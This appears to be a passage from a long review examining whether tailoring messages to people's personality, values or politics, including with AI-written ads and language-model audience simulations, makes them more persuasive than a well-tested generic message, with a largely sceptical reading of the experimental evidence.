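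In the second campaign, Matz and colleagues advertised a crossword app to people with high or low openness. People with low openness installed the app much more often when they saw the ad written for them (0.96% against 0.41%). People with high openness installed it slightly more often when they saw the ad for people with low openness (0.54% against 0.48%), a difference well within the range of chance. The interaction between ad and audience was statistically significant, but there was no crossover, because the ad for people with low openness did at least as well with both groups. An advertiser with these results could have shown everybody that ad and ignored personality.

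The third campaign compared a tailored ad with a generic one, the comparison that matters most to an advertiser deciding whether to tailor at all. The ads promoted a puzzle game to people who liked similar games and tended to be introverted. The company's usual ad began "Ready? FIRE!", while the tailored one suggested a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The tailored ad led 0.37% of people to install the game, compared with 0.32% for the usual one. The main comparison included no extraverted audience, so the tailored ad may simply have been more appealing to people in general. Matz and colleagues report other evidence that this was not the only reason.

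A further problem with all three campaigns, which Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out in 2018, is that Facebook did not randomly decide who saw which ad. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that advertising platforms use algorithms to select which users see each ad, so two ads aimed at the same audience can reach different people. For example, Facebook might show a lively party ad to younger women and a quiet one to older women, and the two groups might differ in how much make-up they buy. Matz and colleagues adjusted for age, but the algorithms can use much more information. In the crossword campaign, one ad reached 18,210 people with low openness and the other reached only 8,926, which shows that the platform did not treat the ads alike.

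The bias could have made matching look either more or less effective than it was. So these campaigns are better evidence of whether people act on an ad than ratings are, but worse evidence of whether personality was the reason than a randomized experiment would be. Researchers have since tried the same kind of matching with AI-written ads, for example in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024).

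### Appealing to the audience's values

It is easier to see why an argument would suit someone's values than why it would suit their level of extraversion. In Bench-Capon's theory, Tom rejects the case for higher taxes because he ranks economic freedom above equality. Maria could try to change his ranking, but finding a different argument for the same policy would probably be easier. She might argue that paying off public debt now would leave people freer to spend their own money later.

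The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer call this moral reframing. In 2013, they reported that American liberals and conservatives differed much less in their environmental attitudes after reading a message that described pollution as contamination. The message appeals to a concern for purity, which is more common among conservatives. In 2015, they reported that conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage when the argument described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans, and that liberals became more supportive of military spending when the argument was that the armed forces help poor and minority recruits get ahead.

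These experiments asked people for their views on the policy, so they measure attitude change and not only ratings. But comparing a patriotic argument with one based on fairness shows only which works better for conservatives. The fairness argument may have put them off, and a message written for everybody might have done as well as the patriotic one.

### How much matching adds

*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants in total, that matched messages to people's motives, such as their values, goals or personality. Moral reframing is one form of this matching. On average, matched messages had a larger effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour than comparison messages did, with a difference of r = .20 (95% confidence interval .18 to .22), or about 0.4 standard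 deviations. Earlier reviews of messages matched to other characteristics, such as age or beliefs about health risks, mostly found average effects below r = .10.

Matched messages had an advantage of .30 over messages that clashed with the person's motives, but only .17 over generic messages. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues argue that matching can look effective partly because the comparison message does harm. Generic messages usually appeal to values that most people in a country share, so they already suit much of the audience. If the main benefit of matching comes from avoiding a clash, a well-written generic message could provide most of that benefit without anyone collecting personal data.

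The advantage was also smaller when researchers matched messages to the person (.17) than when they matched them to the situation or the product (.22). Matching to the product, such as advertising chocolate by its taste and yogurt by its nutritional value, requires no information about the reader. When researchers inferred people's motives from characteristics such as nationality, the average was .14. A persuader who has to guess a stranger's values should therefore expect a smaller advantage over a generic message than the headline figure of .20. These figures come from different experiments, though, so something other than the type of matching may explain the differences.

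Even .17 is surprisingly large. If people's views on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, this would be an advantage of about 10 points over a generic message. Many political messages don't move people that far compared with no message at all. The effect may be this large partly because much of the research is about consumer products, for which effects were larger than for health. It is presumably easier to change someone's opinion of an unfamiliar phone than of the death penalty. About 64% of the studies used students, and effects were larger for short messages that people saw only once.

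Some of the average effect may also come from selective reporting. Overall, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found no strong sign of this, and published articles did not show larger effects than unpublished dissertations. But researchers usually check whether different messages suit different people by testing for an interaction, and many of the results based on interactions fell close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. This suggests that researchers may have favoured results that just passed it.

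Results varied widely between experiments. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate that about half of all matching effects are .20 or larger, but around one in ten is −.20 or worse, meaning the matched message did clearly worse than the alternative. A campaign can't tell in advance which result it will get, so it would still have to test its tailored messages against a generic one.

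## Predicting one person's verdict on one argument

A campaign could test fewer tailored messages on real people if a computer could predict how a particular reader would respond to a particular argument. But the responses that are easiest to predict may be of little use. If Maria already supports higher taxes, a program given only her politics could correctly predict that she will find an argument for them convincing and will still support them after reading it. Neither prediction would help a persuader, because the argument didn't change her view.

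### Votes on a debate site

Much of the research uses debate.org, a now-closed website where two users argued for and against a claim and other users voted on the result. For *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2018) collected 67,315 debates and 198,759 votes from the site. Voters said which side they agreed with before and after the debate. They also said which debater behaved better, had better spelling and grammar, used more reliable sources and made more convincing arguments. Each of these four judgements earned points for a debater, with the most given for convincing arguments. Users could also fill in a profile with their politics, religion and stance on controversial issues such as abortion.

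Durmus and Cardie set two prediction tasks. The political task was to predict which debater a liberal or conservative voter would give more points in a debate between a liberal and a conservative. The religious task was to predict which debater had persuaded a voter in a debate between people of different religious ideologies, such as an atheist and a Christian. It included only voters who changed their position.

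The programs used two kinds of information. One was the voter's similarity to each debater, meaning whether they shared an ideology and how closely their answers on the controversial issues agreed. The other was the language of the debate, such as its length, its vocabulary, its emotional tone, and the number of links, swear words and rhetorical questions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for the best set of features of each kind:

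| | More points, political debates | More points, all debates | Changed the voter's mind, religious debates | Changed the voter's mind, all debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common winner (for or against) | 50.9 | 51.8 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Language only | 59.6 | 56.9 | 65.4 | 61.0 |
| Similarity only | 80.4 | 74.0 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| Both | 81.8 | 75.2 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| Highest possible score for language only | 75.4 | 74.5 | 92.9 | 95.8 |

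In political debates, shared ideology alone predicted a voter's preferred debater 80.4% of the time. Adding language features raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

The last row of the table shows the highest accuracy possible for a program that uses only the debate's text. Everyone who votes on a debate has read the same text, so such a program has to make the same prediction for all of them. If three of four voters prefer the debater arguing for the claim, it can be right about at most three. Across the political debates, this limit was 75.35%. A program given only whether the voter shared a debater's ideology was more accurate than that.

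That doesn't show that ideology changed how voters judged the arguments. A liberal who already agreed with the liberal debater might have voted the same way without reading the debate. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, so some may have rewarded a debater for being a fellow liberal. And the political task predicted points, a rating that includes marks for conduct and spelling. The language features were also crude. Counts of exclamation marks and links are a poor measure of an argument's quality, so the low score for language doesn't mean that the arguments hardly mattered.

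### Voters who changed their minds

Similarity lost most of its advantage when the outcome was a change of mind. In religious debates, the language features predicted who had persuaded the voter exactly as well as shared religion did. The two tasks also differ in topic and in the ideology they use, so the change in outcome may not be the only reason for the difference. But the result fits the death penalty experiments, where people's prior beliefs affected their ratings of the evidence much more than they affected how far the evidence moved them.

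Longpré, Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Persuasion of the Undecided*, looked only at changes of mind. They used 4,360 votes from the same website by people who were undecided before a debate and then chose a side, and 2,642 by people who switched sides. In both groups, information about the audience, including gender and similarity to the debaters, predicted the persuasive side 61.5% of the time, and language features predicted it about 67% of the time. All the features together predicted it 69.0% of the time for undecided voters and 67.2% for those who switched.

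Language therefore did better than audience information, the reverse of the result for political debates. Longpré and colleagues suspect this is because they included every topic, while the earlier work concentrated on politics and religion, where ideology matters more. This can't be the whole explanation, since similarity also did better when the earlier work covered all topics. Another likely reason is that the earlier work used only debates in which the voter shared an ideology with exactly one debater. Without that rule, a voter's ideology often won't favour either debater.

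The most useful audience information was how closely the voter's opinions on other issues matched each debater's, even for undecided voters. People who say they are undecided may therefore already lean one way. Longpré and colleagues also conclude that content matters more to undecided voters and style more to those who switch, but they base this on very small differences. For example, leaving out citations and references to the opponent raised prediction accuracy for undecided voters from 66.95% to 67.20%, or about 11 votes out of 4,360.

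The classifier in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* also had to identify people whose views hardly changed. The programs trained on changes of mind from debate.org didn't have to do this, because the researchers had removed everyone whose position stayed the same. Those programs can help predict which side would persuade someone, but only if we already know that one side will.

### What averaging over raters hides

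The limit on text-only predictions also applies to any single score for an argument. If three liberals rate an article 9 out of 10 and three conservatives rate it 3, its average is 6, the same as an article that all six rate 6. A persuader would want to use these two articles very differently. Researchers often treat disagreement between raters as error and average it away. This makes sense when there is one correct answer, such as the number of spelling mistakes in an article, but two raters can report different effects from the same article and both be right.

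El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *Challenge or Empower*, kept the raters' judgements separate. They recruited 12 liberals and 12 conservatives and had three from each group read each of 1,000 *New York Times* editorials. Readers said whether the editorial had challenged their position, reinforced it or done neither. For example, an editorial about Sean Bell, an unarmed man whom New York police shot dead, challenged the conservatives' position and reinforced the liberals' position.

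Such clear splits were unusual. For 770 editorials, most liberals agreed with each other about the effect, and so did most conservatives. Only 37 of these editorials challenged one side and reinforced the other, while 338 reinforced both. Conservatives reported being challenged in 12% of readings and liberals in 11%. The main difference was that the editorials reinforced liberals in 65% of readings and conservatives in 46%, and more often had no effect on conservatives. Readers said they had changed their position in only 68 of 6,000 readings, or about 1%.

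El Baff and colleagues measured agreement among raters of editorials with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.32 among liberals, 0.29 among conservatives and 0.16 among all raters together, so pooling the two sides hides a real political difference. But 0.32 is still low, which means liberals often disagreed with each other too. Knowing that a reader is liberal would therefore help a persuader predict their response to an editorial, but only a little.

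*Analyzing the Persuasive Effect of Style in News Editorial Argumentation* (El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2020) tried to predict the majority response among liberals and among conservatives from an editorial's content and style. The best model for liberals scored an F1 of 0.43 when each type of response counted equally, compared with 0.23 for random guessing. For conservatives, no model did significantly better than guessing. El Baff and colleagues infer that style matters once a reader shares the newspaper's ideology. That may be true, but they had editorials from only one newspaper and a dozen readers on each side.

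Even the result for liberals would have little practical use. The model was right about 54% of the 196 editorials in the test, while a program that always answered "reinforcing" would have been right about 72%. The model was better at spotting the rarer responses, which a persuader may care about more, but it also raised many false alarms. *Persuasiveness of News Editorials depending on Ideology and Personality* (El Baff, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2020) grouped the same 24 readers by personality and by how extreme their politics were. The best F1 scores for these groups were between 0.37 and 0.42, so grouping readers more finely didn't make their responses easy to predict.

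### Inferring traits from what people write

Most people have not filled in a profile for a persuader to read, but many have written a lot online. In *Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness*, Al-Khatib, Völske and colleagues (2020) tried to infer people's characteristics from their Reddit posts. They studied its ChangeMyView forum, where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

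The researchers inferred three things about each user:

- Interests came from the parts of Reddit in which the user posted.
- Beliefs came from how positive or negative the user's sentences were when they mentioned a topic that has a Wikipedia article.
- Personality came from software that counts words in psychological categories, which they ran on the user's first 1,000 words.

In one test, the program had to distinguish comments that earned a delta from comments of similar length that did not. It was right 57.7% of the time using only the words, and 61.1% when it also used the inferred characteristics of both people. On an older collection from the same forum, a model based on how a comment's wording related to the original post reached 70%, better than any model that used personal characteristics.

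In the other test, the program predicted whether the person who posted an opinion would award a delta to anyone. This is closer to what a persuader needs, because it includes people who didn't change their minds. Given one user who awarded a delta and one who didn't, the program identified the one who did 62% of the time using the personality measures, compared with 52% using the words of the post. No single Big Five trait helped much, and the strongest correlation, for agreeableness, was .075.

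So a person's past writing contains some information about how persuadable they are, at least on a forum where they have asked to be persuaded. It is less clear that this information is about personality, because Al-Khatib and colleagues had no questionnaire scores to compare with their word counts. The counts might instead reflect how politely or formally someone writes.

Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz made that comparison in 2024. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, to estimate people's Big Five traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of .29 with the people's questionnaire scores, even though the models had no special training for the task. If trait scores follow a bell curve, estimates this accurate would correctly place someone above or below average about 59% of the time. An advertiser who used them to send different ads to introverts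 and extraverts would send about four people in ten the wrong ad. Newer models may do better, especially with more writing from each person.

### Language models as judges of other people

A language model can also predict a reader's verdict directly, without estimating traits first. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on political debates from debate.org in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024). They asked GPT-4 which debater most voters had found more convincing. For debates on abortion, gay marriage and the death penalty, they also gave it a voter's demographic details and asked which side that voter agreed with before and after the debate. Voters could be neutral, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

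| | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which debater most voters found more convincing | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| Which side a voter agreed with before the debate | 42.8% | 39.3% |
| Which side a voter agreed with after the debate | 44.4% | 39.9% |

The "people" in the first row are the voters themselves, who agreed with the majority about 61% of the time. Those in the other rows are paid workers who had the same information as GPT-4. GPT-4 was about as good as people at all three tasks, but neither was good at predicting an individual's position.

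A model could do well on the last task by guessing people's prior beliefs and ignoring the debate. If someone supported the death penalty before the debate and still supports it afterwards, for example, an answer of "for" from GPT-4 counts as correct. Rescala and colleagues nevertheless treat the task as a test of whether a model can tell which arguments would persuade a particular kind of person, and warn that such a model could help target propaganda. To find out whether a model can recognise a persuasive argument, researchers would have to score it on the voters who changed position, and on whether it can tell them apart from those who didn't.

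The low scores partly reflect GPT-4's limitations. A conventional program trained on other voters' answers correctly predicted people's pre-debate positions between 55% and 58% of the time, using their demographics and their stances on other issues. GPT-4 was right at most 45% of the time when the researchers gave it those stances too. The profiles therefore contained useful information that GPT-4 didn't extract. GPT-4 is also an old model, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do.

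*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) tests how well a model can predict whether someone will agree with a statement, given different information about that person. On political statements, the model scored 50.1 with no information about the person, which is about what guessing would give. It scored 57.5 with demographics, 56.8 with some of the person's other beliefs, and 58.5 with both. Religious statements were easier, with a score of 65.7 when the model had both. Adding beliefs to demographics helped only a little for both kinds of statement. The model was predicting what people already think, which should be easier than predicting their response to an argument they haven't read.

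Another approach is to learn how a person reads. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) uses a language model to predict which human values a particular person will find in a text, based on that person's own judgements of its sentiment, emotion, arguments and topics. It uses these judgements because people's readings depend on more than broad demographic categories, which is consistent with the disagreement among liberals about the same editorials. To use this method, a persuader would need such judgements from each reader.

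### Simulated audiences

A persuader could ask a language model to play hundreds of different readers and test messages on them, instead of predicting how one real reader would respond. This would cost far less than an experiment and wouldn't require a profile of any particular person, but the simulated readers would need to respond as real ones do.

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 simulation studies, which concluded that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its size and about how responses vary. It also cites SimBench, a test combining 20 datasets, on which the best models score only 40.8 out of 100 for how closely they match the responses of groups. In other research it cites, models that played particular people were worse at predicting reactions to posts than a simple classifier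 based on word frequencies.

Simulations can overestimate or underestimate the size of an effect. In one project, simulated readers exaggerated the effect of rewriting a headline. In another, which used headline experiments by the website Upworthy, the models' raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers. A campaign therefore can't correct a simulation's estimates by always halving or doubling them.

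Simulated people also seem to be too agreeable. Compared with records of real behaviour, the people that language models simulate tend towards an overactive "positive average person", and simulated customers expressed half as much resistance as real people who decided not to buy. Someone who tested a message on them could easily conclude that it would persuade people who would reject it.

The worst problem for tailoring messages may be that simulated audiences vary too little. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated samples don't reproduce the full variation among real people or within subgroups. Suppose half of a real audience moves 10 points towards a message and the other half moves 4 points away from it. A simulation in which everyone moves 3 points towards it would get the average right, but a campaign relying on that simulation would have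 no reason to send the second half a different message.

Data about real behaviour can reduce these errors. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* describes work in which a small language model trained on shoppers' clicks predicted their next actions better than the most advanced general models, which were given only instructions. A company that records how people respond to its messages may therefore predict their responses better than one that asks a chatbot to imagine them. Better predictions help the company persuade people only if different people need different messages.

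## How much the effects of a message differ between groups

Persuasiveness ratings can't show whether different people need different messages. Democrats may rate an article about taxes 8 out of 10 and Republicans 4, yet it could shift both groups' views by 3 percentage points. Guess and Coppock's death penalty reports similarly shifted the views of people who found them unconvincing. Even if the article shifts Democrats' views more, it may still be the best one to send to Republicans.

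### The gain from tailoring

A campaign that is deciding whether to tailor needs to know this quantity:

gain from tailoring = average effect when each group gets its own best message − average effect of the best single message

Suppose an audience consists of two equally large groups, and a campaign has two messages:

| | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets message A | 6 pp | 2 pp | 4 pp |
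| Everyone gets message B | 3 pp | 5 pp | 4 pp |
| Each group gets its best message | 6 pp | 5 pp | 5.5 pp |

Message A works best for group 1 and message B works best for group 2, so this is a crossover interaction. The gain from tailoring the message to each group is 1.5 percentage points.

The campaign gets the whole gain only if it knows which group each person belongs to. If everybody received the wrong message, the average effect would be 2.5 pp. So if the campaign sorts a share p of each group correctly, the average effect is:

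p × 5.5 + (1 − p) × 2.5

If it sorts half of them correctly, the average effect is 4 pp, the same as either message alone, so the gain is zero. Language models' estimates of personality from Facebook posts would put about 59% of people on the correct side of the average, which would give a gain of about 0.3 pp.

If message B instead moves the groups by 5 and 1 percentage points, message A is best for both, so the campaign gains nothing from targeting, however well it sorts people.

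The gain from tailoring also shrinks when one group is much larger than the other. If group 1 makes up 90% of the audience in the first example, sending everyone message A has an average effect of 5.6 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for tailoring.

The gain from tailoring can look much larger when it is measured against a weaker baseline than the best single message. In the beauty retailer's Facebook campaign, ads that matched people's personality led to 54% more purchases than ads that didn't match. But the retailer could have shown everyone the ad for introverts. If the two audiences were equally large, that would have led to about 13.7 purchases per 100,000 people, and matching would have led to 15.2, or 11% more.

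### Groups that move in parallel

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock, who worked with Guess on the death penalty, minimum wage and gun control experiments, argues that persuasive information usually moves different groups in the same direction by about the same amount. The book draws on 23 randomized experiments, according to EGAP, a research network.

For example, an article might move Democrats' average support for a policy from 70 to 74 and Republicans' from 30 to 34. The two groups are still 40 points apart, so the article has neither polarized them nor brought them closer to agreement.

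If every message moved all groups by exactly the same amount, one message would be best for everyone, and tailoring would not help. But if the effects are only about the same, tailoring can help slightly. Suppose message A moves two groups by 4.5 and 3.5 percentage points, and message B moves them by 3.5 and 4.5. Most experiments are too small to detect differences of 1 point, but tailoring would still raise the average effect from 4 to 4.5 points.

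The claim is also only about information, and other kinds of message may work differently. Baxter-King et al. (2025) tested three kinds of message encouraging people to get vaccine booster shots. When information and official guidance worked at all, they moved people by similar amounts regardless of party. Some endorsements divided people by party, depending on how each party saw the endorser, while others put people off in general or had no effect. This fits Bonomi's finding that a disliked speaker can spoil a message. A campaign may therefore have more reason to vary who delivers a message than which facts it contains, if it can find endorsers who help at all.

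### Forty-nine presidential ads

Political ads have small average effects, but they could still have large effects in opposite directions on different groups. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) looked for such differences during the 2016 US presidential election.

In 29 weeks between March and November, researchers ran 59 experiments on 49 campaign ads with 34,000 people. They showed representative samples of Americans either campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked viewers how favourably they saw the candidate and how they planned to vote. Because every experiment used the same design, differences between the results could not come from differences in method.

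On average, the ads moved people's opinion of the candidate by 0.049 points in the intended direction on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 percentage points. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. Independents were no easier to persuade than Democrats or Republicans, and people in closely contested states responded much like people elsewhere.

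Some individual experiments seemed to show larger effects. One in early May found an effect of nearly −0.5 points on favourability, and one in October found more than +0.5. But each experiment had only 1,000 or 2,000 people, so some results will be this far out by chance. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen a few large effects in opposite directions. They might have invented theories about what made those ads or audiences special. The published literature may exaggerate differences between groups for this reason.

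The clearest difference was among Democrats, whose opinions moved by 0.106 points in the intended direction after ads that favoured the Democratic side and by −0.026 after ads that favoured the Republican side. Republicans moved by 0.04 to 0.05 points after both kinds. Even if this difference is real, it doesn't help a campaign choose its ads, because Hillary Clinton's campaign would not have run ads for Donald Trump. To benefit from tailoring, it would have needed one pro-Clinton ad that worked best on Democrats and another that worked best on Republicans.

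Coppock and colleagues also estimated how much the effects varied beyond chance. When they divided viewers by party and by whether their state was closely contested, the standard deviation for favourability was 0.15 points (less than 4 pp). They call this small, but it is three times the average effect. A formal test rejected equal effects for favourability (p = .0002) but not for voting intentions (p = .96). Tailoring might therefore raise an ad's effect by a large percentage and still move few people. The gain might also be smaller than the variation suggests, because some ads were better or worse for everyone, and a campaign can benefit from those differences without tailoring.

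The researchers did not measure personality or moral values, so their results don't rule out that ads work differently on people who differ in those ways.

### Measuring the return to targeting

The gain from tailoring is hard to estimate with a single experiment. If a campaign tests twenty ads and picks the one with the highest score in each group, some of the winners will have won by luck. Their scores will overstate how well they will do next time, especially in small groups. A fair test uses one set of data to pick the ads and another to measure their effects.

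Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested the targeting of political ads in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, which MIT News describes in *Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads or received only basic information about a policy. Some ads supported an immigration bill, the US Citizenship Act of 2021, and others opposed a universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a program to predict which ad would work best on which people.

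In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to get basic information only, an ad chosen at random, the ad that had done best overall, or an ad a program chose for them. The program used one to four of each person's characteristics, such as party, age or moral values.

The targeted ads were 70% more persuasive than the single best ad. This is good evidence that tailoring can make messages more persuasive, because the comparison is with a strong generic message. But targeting people by several characteristics worked no better than targeting them by one, so a campaign that knew only which party people supported could do about as well as one that also knew their age and moral values.

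One possible reason is that each extra characteristic divides the data into smaller groups. Suppose 1,000 people watch an ad and researchers divide them by four yes-or-no characteristics, making 16 groups of about 62 people. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, each group's average has a standard error of nearly 4 points, which is more than many ads change opinions. Programs can reduce this uncertainty by using data from similar groups, but they can't remove it. So people in the same party may still respond differently, but 23,000 participants were not enough to make use of any such differences.

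The gain also depended heavily on the campaign. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, targeted immigration ads were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad, so the gain for basic income must have been smaller than 70%. In a second experiment, the researchers could choose which issue to raise with each person. They found no evidence that this worked better than showing everyone one good, pre-tested ad, but it did work better than broadcasting untested ads.

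A gain of 70% can also be small in absolute terms. If targeting had made the presidential ads 70% more effective, their average effect on favourability would have risen from about 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points.

Later evidence from real campaigns is less encouraging for targeting. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns tested 617 of their own ads on over 500,000 respondents. They found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive the ads were. Campaigns can therefore benefit from testing ads and showing everyone the most persuasive one, so a tailored message has to do better than that ad. In *Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting*, a talk about an ongoing project, Tappin (2024) used hundreds of real ad experiments to simulate what targeting would add. The estimated benefit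 was small, and perhaps negligible given what campaigns currently do.

David Rand, who coauthored the 2023 work with Tappin, points out that an online shop can see who buys its products and use that to keep improving its targeting. A political campaign rarely finds out whether an ad changed somebody's vote, so it has much less to learn from.

Some larger estimates compare targeting with a weaker alternative. Harukawa (2021) found that showing people the ads predicted to work best on them increased dislike of Joe Biden by 8.7 pp in one group of voters, compared with showing them a random ad. But some of that gain may come from avoiding ads that work poorly on everyone. In the earlier example, message A moved the two groups by 6 and 2 pp and message B moved them by 5 and 1. Picking the best message for each person would mean sending everyone message A, which would beat random choice by 0.5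 pp without any tailoring.

More personal data may help in other settings. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimated how messages would affect the energy efficiency of the light bulbs people chose, on a scale where lower is better. With twenty facts about each person, tailored messages gave an average of 1.84, compared with 1.88 for the best single message. With ten facts, the averages were 1.86 and 1.87. These figures are estimates from a statistical model, which are weaker evidence than a second experiment would be.

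### Arguments against one's own party

The most direct evidence against parallel movement comes from conversations with AI. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Most participants discussed each proposal with a language model for three minutes before giving their view. The researchers told some models to argue for the conservative or the liberal side. They gave others no such instruction, but chose them because their answers on the topic already leaned one way.

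Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when the model argued against their own party's side than when it argued for it. The researchers had predicted that people would move about equally far in both cases. The odds ratio was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.83), a difference of 6.1 percentage points. At that ratio, a conversation that doubled the odds of siding with the model among people whose party agreed with it would leave the odds almost unchanged among people whose party disagreed (2 × 0.51 = 1.02).

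This difference is large compared with the average effect of all the conversations, which was 3.5 pp. But there are good reasons to doubt it. The researchers' pilot had suggested the opposite. Of the six moderators they tested, only this one remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and only when they pooled all the conversations. The other five, including trust in language models and interest in politics, showed no reliable effect.

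It is also strange that the difference was almost as large for models without instructions to take a side (an odds ratio of 0.55), since these models had no detectable effect on average. Either they moved some people towards their position and others away from it, or the estimate reflects something besides persuasion. Participants gave their opinion of each proposal only once, so the researchers had to use characteristics such as party and ideology to adjust for what people thought beforehand. Aldahoul and colleagues say that others should replicate the result before anyone treats it as established.

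If it does hold up, persuaders will be able to use it to identify which people are harder to persuade, but not to choose which of several arguments for the same policy to use on them.

### When people can only say yes or no

Aldahoul and colleagues asked people to choose between "support" and "oppose". An outcome like this can make groups look different when a message has moved them equally. Suppose people say yes to a policy if their support is above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a message moves everyone up by 5 points. In the table, opinions in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20:

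| | Average support | Share who say yes | Increase in yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 45 → 50 | 40% → 50% | 10 pp |
| Opposed group | 15 → 20 | 4% → 7% | 3 pp |

The message seems to work more than three times as well on the divided group, but only because more of its members started just below 50. When the effect is measured by odds ratios, the opposed group appears to have moved further, since its odds of saying yes rise by a factor of about 1.7, compared with about 1.5 in the divided group.

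The same problem can hide a real difference. If a message moved the divided group by 3 points and the opposed group by 9, the share saying yes would rise by about 6 percentage points in both groups.

Fu and Slough (2025), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms*, show how differences in a message's effect between groups can mislead researchers about why the message works. In their example, voters learn about a politician's competence from a disaster. They also like or dislike the politician for other reasons, which don't affect how much they learn. The disaster therefore shifts voters' overall opinion of the politician by the same amount however much they liked the politician beforehand. But the number of votes that change does depend on that liking, because only people who were close to switching change their vote. A researcher who looked only at votes might conclude that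 people's feelings about the politician had affected how they took in the news.

Researchers often interpret differences in effects between groups as evidence about how an effect came about. Fu and Slough examined 222 quantitative articles that three leading political science journals published in 2021. Of these, 125 reported such differences, and 82% of those 125 interpreted them this way.

The yes-or-no question probably doesn't explain the result about arguments against people's own party, because it would tend to push the result the other way. Suppose Republicans' average support for a proposal is 70, again with a standard deviation of 20, so 84% of them say yes. An argument for the proposal that moves them all up 5 points raises the share saying yes to 89%, while an argument against it that moves them all down 5 points lowers the share to 77%. They would appear to move further against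 their party than with it, because people who already say yes can't switch to yes.

A campaign may reasonably concentrate on people who are close to changing their vote, but that is no reason to send them a different message. If message A moves everyone 5 points towards yes and message B moves everyone 3, A will produce at least as many yes answers as B in every group. A yes-or-no question can exaggerate or hide differences between groups, but it can't reverse the ranking of two messages from one group to another if each message moves everyone equally.

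## Experiments in which AI tailors a message to a profile

Tappin and colleagues' program chose among existing ads, using data on which ads had persuaded which people. A language model can instead write a new message for each reader in seconds. But it usually has no record of how similar people responded, so it has to guess what would persuade, say, a 50-year-old Republican nurse.

To test whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive, researchers need to compare the tailored message with one that the same model writes for everyone. Many experiments instead compare it with, for example, an ad written for the opposite personality or an argument from a human opponent.

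### Ads written for a personality

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Sandra Matz and colleagues report seven small experiments with 1,788 people in total. In most of them, the researchers asked an OpenAI model for ads aimed at people who were high or low on one trait, using prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants judged the ads and filled in a personality questionnaire.

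People tended to prefer the ad that matched their personality. In an experiment with 471 people, scoring one standard deviation higher in extraversion was associated with a 0.29 standard deviation stronger preference for the ad aimed at extraverts over the one aimed at introverts. Openness had a similar effect, conscientiousness had a less consistent one, and agreeableness had none. Of 33 tests across the project, 20 were statistically significant in the expected direction.

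Most of these tests compared an ad that suited the reader with one that suited somebody else, so a generic ad might have done just as well. Only the last experiment compared tailored ads with generic ones. Its 297 participants had taken part before, so the researchers already knew their personalities. For each person, they told ChatGPT the trait on which that person was most unusual and asked for an ad to suit it. For a weekend in Rome, people rated the tailored ad 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and about $5, and neither was statistically significant.

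Even the Rome result doesn't show that the match with personality caused the effect. The prompt for the generic ad was just "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", while the other prompts specified a particular angle. The ad for people low in conscientiousness, for example, promised lie-ins and no schedule, which might appeal to plenty of organised people too. To rule out this kind of general appeal, the researchers would have had to show some people an ad tailored to a different personality.

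In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Almog Simchon and colleagues asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite British political ads from Facebook to appeal to people high or low in openness. About 800 people per model each rated ten ads for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. With ChatGPT's ads, ratings fell by about 0.03 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and ad. With GPT-3's ads, they fell by 0.01, which was not quite statistically significant. The study included no generic AI-written ads for comparison.

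Simchon and colleagues estimated that matching ads to personality would persuade about 2,490 more people out of every 100,000, which could decide a close election. But they counted people as persuaded if they rated an ad above 3, the middle of the scale, which doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

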